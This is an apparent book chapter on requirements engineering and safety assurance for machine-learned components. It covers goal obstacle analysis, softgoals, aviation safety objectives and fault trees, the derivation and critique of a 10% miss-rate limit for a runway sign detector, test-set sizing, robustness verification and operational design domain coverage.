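First drafts of a goal tree tend to be too optimistic. KAOS deals with this through obstacle analysis, which van Lamsweerde and Letier, in *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, set out. An obstacle O is a condition that defeats a goal and could really occur:

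O, Dom ⊨ not G, and O, Dom ⊭ false

To find obstacles, the analyst lists the conditions that must hold for the goal to succeed and negates each one. The detector can signal a pedestrian only if the camera can see her and she is large enough in the image. Negating these conditions gives two obstacles in Bennaceur and colleagues' model, AdverseWeather and PedestrianSizeTooSmall. AdverseWeather undermines the visibility assumption, while PedestrianSizeTooSmall defeats the detection subgoal even in clear weather.

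The analyst next estimates how likely each obstacle is. Van Lamsweerde's example is an ambulance service that must reach the scene within 14 minutes in at least 95% of cases. Suppose that a crew is outside its familiar area on 20% of trips, that the satellite navigation is broken on 10%, and that a crew with both problems gets lost 95% of the time. The probability of getting lost is then:

0.2 × 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.019

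Adding traffic jams and breakdowns raises the chance of a dispatched ambulance arriving late to 4.3%. With failures elsewhere in the tree, such as a fax that never reaches the crew, the service meets its target time in only 92.8% of cases, so it falls short as a whole even though nearly every part looks reliable.

The calculation treats the obstacles as independent, which could badly mislead someone who applied it to a detector. Fog and small size both lower the detector's confidence, so a child in fog may be much harder to detect than you would expect from the separate figures for fog and for children.

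Van Lamsweerde then lists ways to resolve an obstacle that is too likely or too harmful. The table applies most of them to the crossing.

| Way to resolve the obstacle | Example at the crossing |
|---|---|
| Choose a different refinement | A sensor at the crossing signals approaching cars by radio |
| Give the goal to another agent | A human driver takes over in fog |
| Prevent the obstacle | The car refuses to enter foggy roads |
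| Make the obstacle less likely | The town removes bushes that hide people near the kerb |
| Weaken the goal | The car has to stop only for pedestrians who are visible |
| Reduce the consequences | The car slows down whenever the detector is unsure |
| Change the surroundings | The town lights the crossing |

Van Lamsweerde says weakening the goal is among the most common choices. In the ambulance example, "an ambulance reaches the scene" becomes "an ambulance that has not broken down reaches the scene". The system can now satisfy its goal while the patient is still waiting. Weakening is justified when the original goal was impossible, but someone should then check whether the parent goal still follows from the weaker version. Often it follows only with a further subgoal, such as sending a second ambulance.

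### Goals that are met to a degree

The crossing model also contains the goal SmoothBraking. The conditions for a correct refinement don't apply to it, because no particular rate of slowing separates smooth braking from rough braking. Requirements engineers call a goal like this a softgoal, meaning that it has no clear-cut test of success but people can still say that one design meets it better than another.

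The usual way to reason about softgoals is the non-functional requirements (NFR) framework. "Non-functional" refers to qualities such as speed and security, rather than the tasks a system performs. *Representing and Reasoning with Non-Functional Requirements* (Mylopoulos and Chung, 2025) looks back on the 1992 paper that proposed the framework. A link between two goals records whether one helps or hurts the other. The developer looks for a design that is good enough on each softgoal, an approach the economist Herbert Simon called "satisficing".

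*The NFR Framework in Action*, a textbook chapter, works through a credit card system that should be secure and fast. Storing account data uncompressed helps response time but hurts the goal of saving space. Checking every user against eligibility rules helps confidentiality and accuracy but slows the system down. The developer marks each option as accepted or rejected, then works up the graph that links options to goals. Each goal gets the same mark as the item below it if the link between them is helpful, and the opposite mark if the link is harmful.

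Response time has two favourable marks and one unfavourable one. The procedure has no rule for resolving this conflict, so the developer marks response time as good enough, reasoning that an optimised check "will not hurt response time much". This may well be true, but it is a guess. The method's advantage is that it records the guess in the graph, where a colleague can challenge it or measure the delay.

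The marks also lose information as they move upwards. Van Lamsweerde's *Reasoning About Alternative Requirements Options* compares emailing people with reading their electronic calendars as ways for a meeting scheduler to find out when they are free. Emailing is more accurate but slower. After a few levels of helping and hurting, both options come out as "undetermined" on the top goal, so the marks don't help a company choose between them.

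### What a threshold decides

Trustworthiness is like a softgoal. Abeywickrama and colleagues list seven groups of factors that can affect an autonomous system's trustworthiness, including explainability, robustness, security, regulation and human values. A system can always be somewhat more robust or easier to explain, so there is no point where it becomes trustworthy and further improvement stops mattering.

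Some parts of "trustworthy" do have clear tests. Van Lamsweerde points out that "sensitive information is never disclosed" is a non-functional goal but not a softgoal, since a single leak violates it. Treating such a goal as a matter of degree would let a developer trade away something that people expected to be absolute. Refining "trustworthy" therefore includes separating the goals that allow trade-offs from those that don't.

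For the softgoals, van Lamsweerde recommends adding a "fit criterion", which states how far the system must meet the goal. For example, "a convenient schedule" becomes a meeting date that suits at least 90% of the people invited. *Non-functional Requirements as Qualities, with a Spice of Ontology* (Li, Horkoff and colleagues) proposes a modelling language built on a similar idea, in which each non-functional requirement is a requirement on a quality.

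Whoever writes the 90% criterion makes several decisions. The criterion treats a schedule as convenient for anyone who is free on the date, even someone who faces a four-hour journey. It counts every guest equally, so the meeting can go ahead without the only person who understands the budget. It also allows the organiser to leave out the same part-time worker every week. Writing "the detector misses at most 10% of signs in the test set" involves similar decisions. That limit treats a missed sign beside a runway in use the same as one on a quiet taxiway, and it allows all of the misses to occur at a single airport.

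A threshold also discards the preference for doing better. Detectors that miss 9% and 1% of signs both pass, although anyone who wanted a trustworthy system would prefer the 1%. Van Lamsweerde's scoring method keeps some of this information by using an ideal value as well as a limit:

score = 1 − |ideal − measured value| / limit

With an ideal of 0% and a limit of 10%, the two detectors score 0.1 and 0.9. Engineers can use the limit to reject bad designs and the score to choose between acceptable ones. The score still depends on the decision to measure misses across the whole test set, so it doesn't show that all the misses come from one airport.

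### Rules with exceptions

Many expectations of a trustworthy system are social norms, which are awkward to express as a percentage. A rescue robot should respect an injured person's privacy, for example, but "respects privacy 95% of the time" is an odd thing to ask of it. Researchers on autonomous systems group such norms under the acronym SLEEC, for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. They write each one as a rule with a trigger, a response and any exceptions. An invented rule for the robot could be:

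When the robot finds an injured person, it sends live video to the medical team within 30 seconds. If the person refuses and their life is not in danger, it sends only the location.

The trigger is finding an injured person, and the response is sending the video. The person's refusal is an exception, and danger to life is an exception to that exception, so the robot sends the video if the person refuses but their life is in danger. Writing a norm this way turns it into a behavioural goal that engineers can check. They can also test a set of rules for consistency. If another rule forbids filming inside a private home, the two rules conflict when the robot finds an injured person there, and designers can resolve the conflict before the robot is deployed.

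Somebody still has to decide whether danger to life outweighs a refusal, and a doctor, a lawyer and a patient may disagree. The rule also works only if the robot can tell when a person is refusing. A shaken head may be a refusal or a sign of pain, and the software that distinguishes them is likely to be another learned component with its own miss rate. Abeywickrama and colleagues argue that developers have to build such norms into emergency systems from the start because adding them afterwards is too late, and the robot's need for a way to recognise refusal supports their argument.

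### Finding obstacles by making the system fail

Analysts find obstacles by reasoning about what a component needs to succeed, but nobody knows everything a trained detector needs. REAL, a framework Bennaceur and colleagues published in June 2026, therefore starts from failures. Its users search for situations in which the system violates a requirement, group these failures into obstacles, and then repair the system or change the requirements and assumptions.

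To find failures, the team wrote a grammar of crossing scenarios, each with an actor, surroundings and a behaviour. A search program used it to generate scenarios, favouring those that led to collisions, late braking or needless braking. The team ran these in the CARLA driving simulator, starting with 25 varied runs and then changing one factor at a time. The tests of distance and crossing direction used 15 runs for each combination of distance, direction and pedestrian type. The clothing tests used 15 runs each for adults and children, three times as many as the fog tests. The researchers grouped the failures by hand under three obstacles: small size, low visual contrast and poor visibility.

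The 1,000 added images of child pedestrians that restored braking in fog also cut collisions from 100% to 0% in the clear-weather scenarios that had failed. Retraining with 50 labelled failures raised the detector's confidence by less than 5% and did not fix the failures with children and fog, which suggests that correcting a few mistakes may not be enough to fix a systematic weakness. But the 1,000 images and the tests both came from CARLA, whereas the original detector was trained on photographs. Some of the improvement may come from learning what CARLA's children look like, which would not help on a real street.

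A larger version of the detector scored 0.55 instead of 0.47 on a standard measure of accuracy, but took 7.22 milliseconds per image instead of 5.62. At short distances the car braked late and still violated its safety requirement, which the team attributes to the extra delay. The extra 1.6 milliseconds seems too small to explain this, since a car at 50 km/h covers only about 2 centimetres in that time. If delay was the cause, it must also have grown elsewhere in the system. The result still shows why "detect" and "brake" are incomplete subgoals without a time limit. A team that required only an accuracy score would have counted the larger detector as an improvement.

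The cautious-braking repair cut collisions with children from 100% to 8%. It had the car start to brake at 30% confidence, brake harder as confidence rose, and brake fully above 85%. With only 25 runs, the true collision rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 26%. A car that reacts at 30% confidence will probably also brake for more shadows, which hurts SmoothBraking. The result counts collisions but not needless stops, and the researchers leave measuring jerky braking to future work.

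Some failures also led the team to change the requirements and assumptions. After the failures in fog and with low-contrast clothing, they added explicit visibility limits to the operational design domain. They also added limits on delay and detector confidence, and replaced the simple promise to brake with a graded one, in which braking depends on the detector's confidence. In KAOS terms, this weakens the braking goal in the hope that the parent goal will hold more often.

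Bennaceur and colleagues present the study as a demonstration of REAL, not as proof that it works better than other methods. They did not compare REAL with another requirements process, and a team without it could have found the same repairs. They tested only one learned component, and their tests included no cyclists, dogs or people who fall over. No outside stakeholders took part, so the researchers chose the goals and repairs themselves, and nobody had to say whether hitting a child in 2 of 25 runs was acceptable.

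## From a safety target to an accuracy figure

Aviation regulators decide how often a failure is acceptable before anyone designs the part that might fail. They grade each possible failure by the harm it could do, and the grade sets both a limit on the failure's probability and the rigour of the development work. Safety engineers then divide the limit among the parts of the system. Pai continues this division down to a single camera image to get the 10% limit for the detector of No Entry signs. The calculation is short enough to check by hand, but it relies on a false assumption about successive images.

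### Severity and quantitative safety objectives

*System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration for makers of large aircraft, describes a functional hazard assessment as an early step. Engineers ask what would happen if each of the aircraft's functions stopped working or worked wrongly. They then put each failure into one of five classes based on its effects on the aircraft, its crew and other people.

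Four of the classes have a quantitative safety objective, which is the highest acceptable average probability of the failure. Each class also corresponds to an assurance level, which Schumann lists in *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications*.

| Severity | Example of an effect | Limit per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A |
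| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | A significant increase in the crew's workload | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | A slight increase in the crew's workload | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | None | E |

The limits are order-of-magnitude figures, and the FAA treats a calculation that meets them as some evidence of safety, but not necessarily enough. It doesn't require a calculation for minor failures.

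Pai classes a missing or false sign warning as minor, which gives a limit of 0.001 per flight hour. Pilots are still expected to look for the signs themselves, and the device is a backup in case they are distracted. The class therefore depends on how the detector is used, so the same network could face a much stricter limit in another role. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) describes several versions of a similar detector. One that only points out signs to the pilot needs level D, and one that can also brake the aircraft automatically needs level C. A version that helps steer the aircraft autonomously needs level B or A, and its limit can be a million times stricter than the limit for the pilot's aid.

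### Why software has a level but no failure probability

Engineers can use records of similar parts to estimate how often a pump or a circuit board will fail. Conventional software doesn't wear out. It fails because of an error in the requirements, the design or the code, and the same conditions will cause the same failure again. Once developers correct the error, the old failure rate no longer applies. They also can't measure a rate as low as one failure in a billion hours by testing, since a billion hours is more than 100,000 years.

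For these reasons, aviation guidelines avoid failure probabilities for software. They require developers to look for errors and correct them, and the assurance level sets how thorough this work must be. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, describe one usual requirement: tracing every requirement to the lines of code that implement it, the tests of that code and their results. Level A means that developers did the most demanding version of this work, not that the software fails once in a billion hours.

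A learned component is harder to classify. A frozen network doesn't wear out either, but its developers expect it to get some new images wrong, and they can't find and correct all of those errors in advance. Pai therefore gives the component a quantitative safety objective as well as an assurance level, and expects regulators to require both. The probability comes from the images the network receives:

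P(wrong answer) = Σ 1_f(x) × Pr(x)

Here Pr(x) is how often image x occurs in use, and 1_f(x) is 1 if the network gets that image wrong and 0 otherwise. The sum is the total frequency of the images the network gets wrong.

The formula would also work for a conventional program with a bug if someone knew which inputs triggered it, but anyone who knew that would fix the bug. The developers of a network, however, have to release it knowing that it will get some proportion of images wrong.

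### Dividing the target with a fault tree

A fault tree starts from an unwanted event and branches down to its possible causes. At an "or" gate, any one cause is sufficient, so engineers add the causes' probabilities, which is accurate enough when those probabilities are small. At an "and" gate, every cause has to occur, and engineers can multiply the probabilities if the causes are independent.

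Suppose the detector misses one sign in 5,000 and a pilot overlooks one in 1,000. If these failures are independent, both miss the same sign once in 5 million. Assuming independence may be reasonable when the pilot is looking down at a checklist, since this doesn't affect the camera. But fog hides a sign from both, so multiplying gives far too low a figure. The FAA guards against this error by counting any failures that cannot be shown to be independent as a single failure.

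The top event in Pai's tree is a malfunction of the warning. It can result from a fault in the cockpit display, in the controller that issues the warning, or in the learned component, which can confirm a sign that isn't there or fail to confirm one that is. The tree leaves out errors in conventional software because they have no probability to enter. This follows standard practice, which reserves such figures for hardware, but including the learned component's errors departs from it. Paul, Prince and colleagues, in a report for the FAA, also look for failure conditions specific to AI by assessing a runway-alignment system at several levels.

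The figures in the tree come from *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (2024), an earlier study of the same warning system by Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues. They start from the limit of 0.001 per flight hour for the whole warning function. They allot 0.0004 per flight to signs that the learned component misses, then halve this because an average flight passes two No Entry signs. The result is 0.0002, or one in 5,000. Pai states this as a limit per taxi operation, although the halving suggests that it should apply to each sign.

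When a risk arises only in one phase of a flight, such as taxiing, the FAA doesn't let manufacturers average it over the whole flight. The failure has to meet the limit during that phase, so a limit of 0.001 per hour becomes 0.001 per flight. A four-hour flight is therefore allowed a probability of 0.001, not 0.004.

### Sharing an integrity level between parts of a car

Carmakers grade hazards in a similar way under ISO 26262, the standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Its Automotive Safety Integrity Levels run from A to D, with D the strictest, the reverse of aviation's order. Engineers choose the level based on how severe the harm could be, how often the dangerous situation arises, and whether the driver could still avoid an accident. The level determines how rigorously they must analyse, design and verify the parts that prevent the harm.

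The standard also allows decomposition, in which engineers split a demanding requirement between redundant parts that each carry a lower level. For example, two sufficiently independent parts developed to level B can together meet a level D requirement. In the car at the crossing, a camera and a radar could each look for pedestrians, and the car would brake if either found one. Engineers can develop each part less rigorously because an error in one is unlikely to coincide with an error in the other. That reasoning fails if both parts depend on the same power supply or the same faulty code.

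Learned parts can also share a weakness from their training. If a company trained the camera and radar models on recordings from the same test drives, and those drives included few children, both models might miss a child even if their wiring and code were separate.

Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems*, propose a network with a separate branch for each type of sensor, such as a camera or a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The network combines the branches' outputs, so it should be able to keep working if one sensor degrades. They liken the branches to the independent parts in ISO 26262. However, their design projects the lidar's measurements onto the camera's image, so an error in aligning the two could affect the combined result even if both sensors work. The paper presents a concept without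 experiments and leaves checking the branches' independence to future work. A carmaker would need that check before it could justify a lower ISO 26262 level for each branch.

### From one sign to twelve images

The aircraft's learned component uses 12 images to decide whether a sign is there, a number that depends on the time available. At the maximum taxiing speed of 30 knots, the aircraft covers 46 metres during the pilot's assumed reaction time of 3 seconds, and another 20 metres while braking. Starting detection 85 metres from the sign therefore leaves about 19 metres for detection, or 1.2 seconds. Twelve images in that time is about ten per second.

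After the model classifies the images, ordinary code counts the hits, meaning the images in which the model found the sign. Under Pai's rule, 6 or more hits confirm the sign, so the component fails if there are 7 or more misses.

Let p be the probability that the model misses the sign in one image. If p is the same for every image, and a miss in one image doesn't make a miss in another more likely, the number of misses follows a binomial distribution. The probability that the component misses the sign is then:

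P(7 or more misses) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i = 7 to 12

C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the 12 images are the misses. There are 792 ways to have exactly 7 misses. At a 10% miss rate, the calculation is:

- Exactly 7 misses: 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.0000468
- Exactly 8 misses: 495 × 0.1⁸ × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.0000032
- 9 or more misses: about 0.0000002

The total is about 0.00005, a quarter of the 0.0002 target. In the formula, the total reaches the target at a miss rate of about 12.4%, so a limit of 10% leaves some margin. A 10% miss rate could be acceptable because the component fails only if the model misses most of the images of the same sign.

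The 10% limit also depends on the number of hits required. The model could miss up to about 17% of images and still meet the target if 5 hits were enough, but only about 8% if 7 were required. Requiring fewer hits makes missed signs less likely but false warnings more likely, because fewer mistaken detections are enough to confirm a sign that isn't there. Pai leaves false warnings to future work and acknowledges that omitting them makes the requirements too optimistic.

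Dmitriev and colleagues chose 5 hits and a miss rate of up to 19%. They used the Poisson distribution, which approximates the number of rare events when there are many opportunities for them. It isn't well suited to 12 images with a fairly high miss rate, and it even gives some probability to 13 misses out of 12. Pai replaces it with the binomial distribution, under which their choice gives a failure probability of about 0.0004, twice the target. Pai also corrects the earlier fault tree, which treated a missing warning as a loss of the warning function. A warning can also be missing when all the equipment is working but the model fails to recognise the sign.

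### How many test images are enough

A miss rate measured on a test set is only an estimate of the true rate, and it may be too low by chance. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of a large error. For N independent images drawn from the conditions of use:

P(|true miss rate − measured miss rate| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2Nε²)

The tolerance ε is the largest error the engineers are willing to accept. Pai sets it at half the margin between the 10% limit and the 12.4% at which the component would just meet its target:

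ε = 0.5 × (0.124 − 0.1) = 0.012

A detector that misses exactly 10% of the test images should then have a true miss rate of at most 11.2%. At that rate, the binomial formula gives a failure probability of about 0.0001, half the target.

The engineers also choose the highest acceptable probability, δ, that the error exceeds this tolerance. Pai uses 0.001. Setting the right-hand side of the inequality to at most δ and solving for N gives:

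N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) = ln(2,000) / (2 × 0.012²) ≈ 26,392.02

The test set therefore needs 26,393 images. Halving the tolerance ε would raise that to more than 105,000. Hoeffding's inequality gives a conservative estimate because it holds whatever the true miss rate is. A normal approximation, which Pai mentions as an alternative, would need only about 6,800 images for a miss rate near 10%.

The value of 0.001 is the chance that the test set gives a misleading result, a risk the engineers take once, when they test the detector. The safety target of 0.0002 applies every time an aircraft approaches a sign. If the test result is misleading, every aircraft with the detector has the same unexpectedly high miss rate.

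### When the misses come together

Both calculations require independent images, but the 12 images of a sign are taken within about 1.2 seconds. Fog, low sun or dirt on the lens will hardly change in that time. If the model misses the sign in one image, it is likely to miss it in the next one too.

In the extreme case, the model gives the same answer for all 12 images of a sign. A model with a 10% miss rate would then miss every image of one sign in ten, and requiring 6 hits would make no difference. The component would fail 10% of the time, 500 times the target, even though the model met its limit exactly.

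*CoDANN II*, a report by the European regulator EASA and the company Daedalean, explains when errors are likely to come in runs. Sometimes a model gets an isolated image wrong, and changing a single pixel might correct the answer. Such errors should be roughly independent from one image to the next. But if the model had little training data for the current conditions, or the conditions make the task harder, an error in one image makes an error in the next more likely. An average over all conditions can hide this weakness, so the report recommends checking performance separately under different operating conditions.

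Even a small number of difficult approaches can make the component fail to meet its target. Suppose low sun affects one approach in 100, and the model misses 60% of the images on those approaches. It misses about 9.5% on the other 99, so the average is still 10%. Even if misses are independent within each approach, the component will fail on about two-thirds of the low-sun approaches and so miss about 0.7% of all signs, 33 times the target. If the component always failed under some condition, that condition would have to occur on fewer than one approach in 5,000 for the component to meet the target.

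The binomial formula becomes even less believable for more severe failures. With the same rule of 6 hits in 12, a fairly ordinary model that missed 2% of images would meet a target of one in a billion using only 1.2 seconds of video. But under the FAA's definition of a single failure, twelve misses caused by the same patch of fog count as one failure, and the FAA doesn't allow any single failure to be catastrophic.

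Durand and colleagues take a different approach with a model that detects runways for a landing aircraft. They class a missed runway as a major failure and set a target failure probability of 0.0001 per approach. To estimate the actual probability, they run the model on simulated images from different distances and angles, weighted by how often each would occur. They don't lower the estimate to account for the model seeing the same runway several times, which avoids assuming that successive misses are independent. This makes the requirement on the model far stricter than 10%. In an example that they deliberately stopped early, the estimate was 0.0058, 58 times the target. One remedy they suggest is to use the model only within 2 nautical miles of the runway, where it performs better.

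### Pai's reply to the objection

Pai accepts that the images are not independent, but replies that the binomial model serves only to set the requirements. Engineers should verify the finished component against them using realistic, correlated images. These requirements include the 10% limit for the model and the 0.0002 limit for the whole component. A component whose misses came in long runs could pass the 10% test but should fail the 0.0002 test.

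This is a good defence of 10% as a starting point for design. A team has to give its model developers some figure to aim for, and it can tighten the figure if the whole component later fails its test. But Pai also argues that the requirements meet the safety target "by construction", which is true only if misses are independent. In goal-refinement terms, the 10% limit and the rule of 6 hits imply the component's target only under the domain assumption of independence, which is known to be false. The refinement is therefore incomplete, and someone who verifies only the 10% limit has not shown that the component is safe enough.

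Another argument in the paper has the same weakness, because a real model whose misses occur together can behave worse than one that misses the same number of images at random. Pai reasons that random misses lie between the best case, in which the model gets every image right, and the worst, in which it gets every image of a sign wrong, and concludes that requirements based on random misses cover the worst tolerable behaviour.

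Another requirement does apply to each group of 12 images, and limits the proportion of misses to 0.187, which allows 2 misses but not 3. Checking this limit doesn't show whether misses tend to occur in the same groups, because at a 10% miss rate, a model with independent misses would exceed it in about 11% of groups, while a model that always gave the same answer for all 12 images would exceed it in 10%.

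The test of the whole component is therefore the one that matters. To show a failure probability below 0.0002, with the same 0.001 chance of being misled, engineers would need about 34,500 independent approaches with no missed signs. Accepting a 5% chance of being misled would reduce this to about 15,000. Pai doesn't give a figure for this test, and the 26,393 images can't replace it. If they came in groups of 12, they would cover only about 2,200 approaches. If the answers within each group always agreed, the tolerance would grow from 1.2 percentage points to about 4.2, so the true miss rate could be 14% when the measured rate is 10%.

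Existing test sets can be much smaller. Durand and colleagues tested their runway detector on 3,488 images from only 9 flights. No landing contributed images to both the training and test sets, so the model wasn't tested on scenes it had already seen. But the test images still aren't independent of each other, because many show the same runway in the same weather. By Hoeffding's inequality, even 3,488 independent images would give a tolerance of 3.3 percentage points, and engineers could learn almost nothing about a miss rate near 10% from 9 independent samples.

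Engineers can rely less on the assumption by applying the 10% limit separately to each difficult condition, as the EASA report's advice on averages suggests. The detector that missed 60% of images in low sun would then fail, even though its overall average was acceptable. They could also add a source of information that fails for different reasons, such as a map of the airport's signs combined with satellite positioning. Taking more images per second would help much less, because the extra images would show the same sign in the same fog.

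## Stating what a learned component must do

A maximum miss rate limits how often a detector may be wrong, but doesn't define the right answer for a particular image. Specifications for conventional software usually do define the right output. For example, a routine that sorts names must return the same names in alphabetical order, and a tester can check any output against this definition. There is no such definition for "detect pedestrians", because nobody can write out g, the function that gives the right answer for every image.

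### Where tracing stops

Aircraft developers use the term flow-down for refining requirements from the whole aircraft to individual lines of code. A reviewer can also work upwards by picking a line and asking which requirement it serves, since code that serves none is suspect.

A trained network breaks this chain at the bottom. The same weights help recognise adults, children and lamp posts, so a reviewer can't find the ones that implement "detect children" or spot any that serve no requirement. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation about a draft aviation standard, similarly notes that training produces the low-level design, which nobody can trace directly to functional needs.

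EASA (2026) told Asia-Pacific aviation authorities that the behaviour of such systems "may be difficult to describe fully through flow-down of requirements". Requirements on the detector's response time, input format and overall miss rate still flow down as usual. Below that level, engineers have to settle for statements they can check without completely defining the right answer, mainly about average performance, local robustness, and rules linking inputs to outputs.

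### Average performance

A requirement on average performance, such as the sign detector's 10% limit, restricts how often the model f disagrees with g over a described population of inputs. It does not restrict which inputs the model gets wrong, so a good average can hide total failure on one group. For example, if 1 in 50 pedestrians uses a wheelchair, and a detector misses every wheelchair user but only 8% of other pedestrians, its overall miss rate is 9.84%, which passes a 10% limit.

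Engineers can set a separate limit for wheelchair users, but the number of groups grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no features, such as night, rain and whether the person is a child, give 1,024 combinations, and many will have no test images. Engineers also can't set a limit for a group they haven't thought of.

### Local robustness

Local robustness means that small changes to an input don't change the answer. A model is locally robust at x if:

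f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The expression ‖x′ − x‖ is the distance between the two inputs, and ε is the largest distance the requirement covers. For images, engineers often measure distance by the largest change in any one pixel. If brightness runs from 0 to 255 and ε is 2, most pixels can take five values. A grey image with a million pixels then has up to 5^1,000,000 variants, which is far too many to test, so a program has to analyze them all at once. *DeepSafe* (2017), a paper on checking robustness, notes that developers train and test networks on finite sets of inputs, but for a safety-critical system they may want proof that covers every possible input.

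The definition compares the model's outputs only with each other, so a detector that always answers "no pedestrian" is perfectly robust but useless. If a working detector misses a child in image x and is robust there, it will also miss the child in every nearby variant of x.

Requiring robustness everywhere would also be a mistake. A photograph of an empty road can be blended into one of the same road with a child on it in at most 128 steps, with no pixel changing by more than 2 at each step. A model that was robust at every image along the way would have to give the same answer for both photographs. Engineers therefore require robustness only around chosen images, usually ones the model already classifies correctly, and they need a separate accuracy requirement.

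The choice of distance also causes problems. Brightening the whole photograph by 3 levels exceeds the limit of 2, although anyone would still see the same child. Fog changes many pixels by far more. If engineers raise ε enough to include fog, they also include images in which the child has vanished and "pedestrian" is no longer a reasonable answer. Local robustness is a good requirement for faint sensor noise and tiny changes made by attackers, but it doesn't cover most of the variation a car meets on the road.

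### Rules for inputs with physical meaning

Some networks take inputs that each mean something on their own. The networks in a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, take five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its relative heading, and the two aircraft's speeds. They score five pieces of advice, "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right, and the prototype chooses the one with the lowest score.

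An expert can write rules for these inputs without knowing the best advice in every situation. One rule that *Reluplex* (2017) checked applies when the other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians (about 3 degrees) of straight ahead, and flying almost directly towards the first aircraft, with both travelling at more than 950 feet per second. Under these conditions, "clear of conflict" must never have the lowest score.

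Reluplex is a solver that searches for a counterexample, an input within those ranges for which "clear of conflict" does win. If none exists, the rule holds for every input in the ranges, tested or not. The search is hard because each unit in the network has two cases: it outputs zero when its weighted sum is negative and the sum itself otherwise. A network with 300 such units has up to 2^300 combinations of cases. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that Reluplex delays splitting into cases, which lets it handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could. The proof applies to the network as the solver represents it, so developers need further evidence once they convert the network for a chip.

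The rule excludes an absurd answer, but passing it does not show that the network gives good advice in time to act on it, because at those speeds the aircraft are less than a second from collision. A network that always advised a strong left turn would pass. Engineers need many such rules, and the specification does not constrain the network's behaviour where no rule applies.

Nobody can write a similar rule for a camera, because the brightness of one pixel means nothing by itself. A rule that began "if the image shows a pedestrian" would need a pedestrian detector to decide when it applied. ACAS Xu has another advantage. Its developers trained the networks to compress a large table of precomputed advice, so g is known for the entries in that table. Engineers can find every entry where the network disagrees with the table and store the correct answer in a smaller table alongside the network.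 This design is called a Safety Net. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), which examines it, cites a review of certification methods that found no single method sufficient at every level of criticality.

### Requirements on the data

Since developers can't write the behaviour down directly, they also set requirements on the examples the model learns it from. EASA's paper for the Asia-Pacific authorities suggests that regulators ask how an applicant selected, labelled and protected its datasets, and whether the data are representative.

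Labels matter because they stand in for g. Someone has to decide whether "pedestrian" includes a person on a scooter, or a child hidden behind a parked car except for one hand. If labellers overlook small, distant children, the model may learn to ignore them, and the test will count each miss as a correct answer. A requirement could specify that two people label every image independently and a third resolves their disagreements. This would catch careless errors, but not a mistake in the instructions they all followed.

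Coverage means that the data include every relevant combination of conditions. Representativeness means that each condition appears about as often as it will in use. These aims conflict. In a representative set of 10,000 images, fog that occurs 1% of the time appears in about 100. If the detector misses 10 of those, its true miss rate in fog could plausibly be from 5% to 18%. Including 2,000 foggy images in the set gives a better estimate for fog but distorts the overall miss rate. A detector that misses 40% of foggy images and 5% of clear ones would miss 12% of that set, but only about 5.4% of images in use. If developers know how often each condition occurs, they can avoid the conflict by measuring each one separately and weighting the results by frequency.

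In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) give engineers a way to count how much of an operational design domain (ODD) the data covers. They used VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision, and divided each of its five inputs into small ranges, or bins. For example, relative altitude has 100 bins of 30 feet each, and the time until the aircraft are closest has 60 bins of one second each. A combination of bins, one from each input, counts as covered if at least one data point falls in it. There are 55,296,000 combinations.

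The team reduced this number to 192,000 by ignoring the system's previous advice and fixing the other aircraft's vertical rate. They then removed combinations that could not lead to a collision. With 6 seconds left and a maximum vertical rate of 3,200 feet per minute, an aircraft can close a gap of only 320 feet. Adding the 100 feet that count as a near miss gives 420 feet, so larger gaps at that time need no testing. Removing these combinations and those in which the aircraft were moving apart left 76,416.

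The existing dataset had 1.97 million rows but covered only 2,001 of these combinations, or 2.62%. The team had not collected the data with coverage in mind. The method listed the missing combinations, which engineers can turn into new simulations.

The claim by Stefani and colleagues that their reduction discards no safety-relevant combination holds only if the other aircraft flies level. If both aircraft descend and the higher one descends faster, they get closer, yet the method removes that case as harmless. The level-flight assumption also removed far more combinations than the careful physical argument did. A dataset that covered all 76,416 combinations would therefore still not cover climbing or descending intruders. Stefani and colleagues call coverage necessary but not sufficient for safety, because a bin counts as covered even if the model gives the wrong advice there.

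### Writing down the operational design domain

Engineers need a written list of conditions before they can measure average error or count covered bins. EASA separates the "operational domain" of the whole system from the "operational design domain" of the learned component, which has to be more detailed because it guides data collection. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) defined both domains for pyCASX, a research system based on ACAS Xu and its counterpart for crewed aircraft. pyCASX has one component for vertical advice and another for horizontal advice.

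The team began with a description of how pilots would use the system and listed the conditions for the whole aircraft. For each condition, they asked whether it mattered to the vertical component. Latitude didn't, so they dropped it. They then restated the remaining conditions in terms of what the component receives. The system's altitude range, for instance, became the difference in altitude between the two aircraft. If each can climb or descend at 5,000 feet per minute and the component looks 60 seconds ahead, the largest relevant difference is 10,000 feet. Finally, they looked for further conditions in the sensors, a diagram of an encounter, and an existing dataset. The finished table has 16 rows, of which these are examples:

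| Condition | Permitted values | Distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Flight rules | Instrument or visual | Blank |
| Intruder's vertical rate | −5,000 to 5,000 feet per minute | Blank |
| Relative altitude | −10,000 to 10,000 feet | Blank |
| Time until loss of separation | 0 to 60 seconds | Blank |
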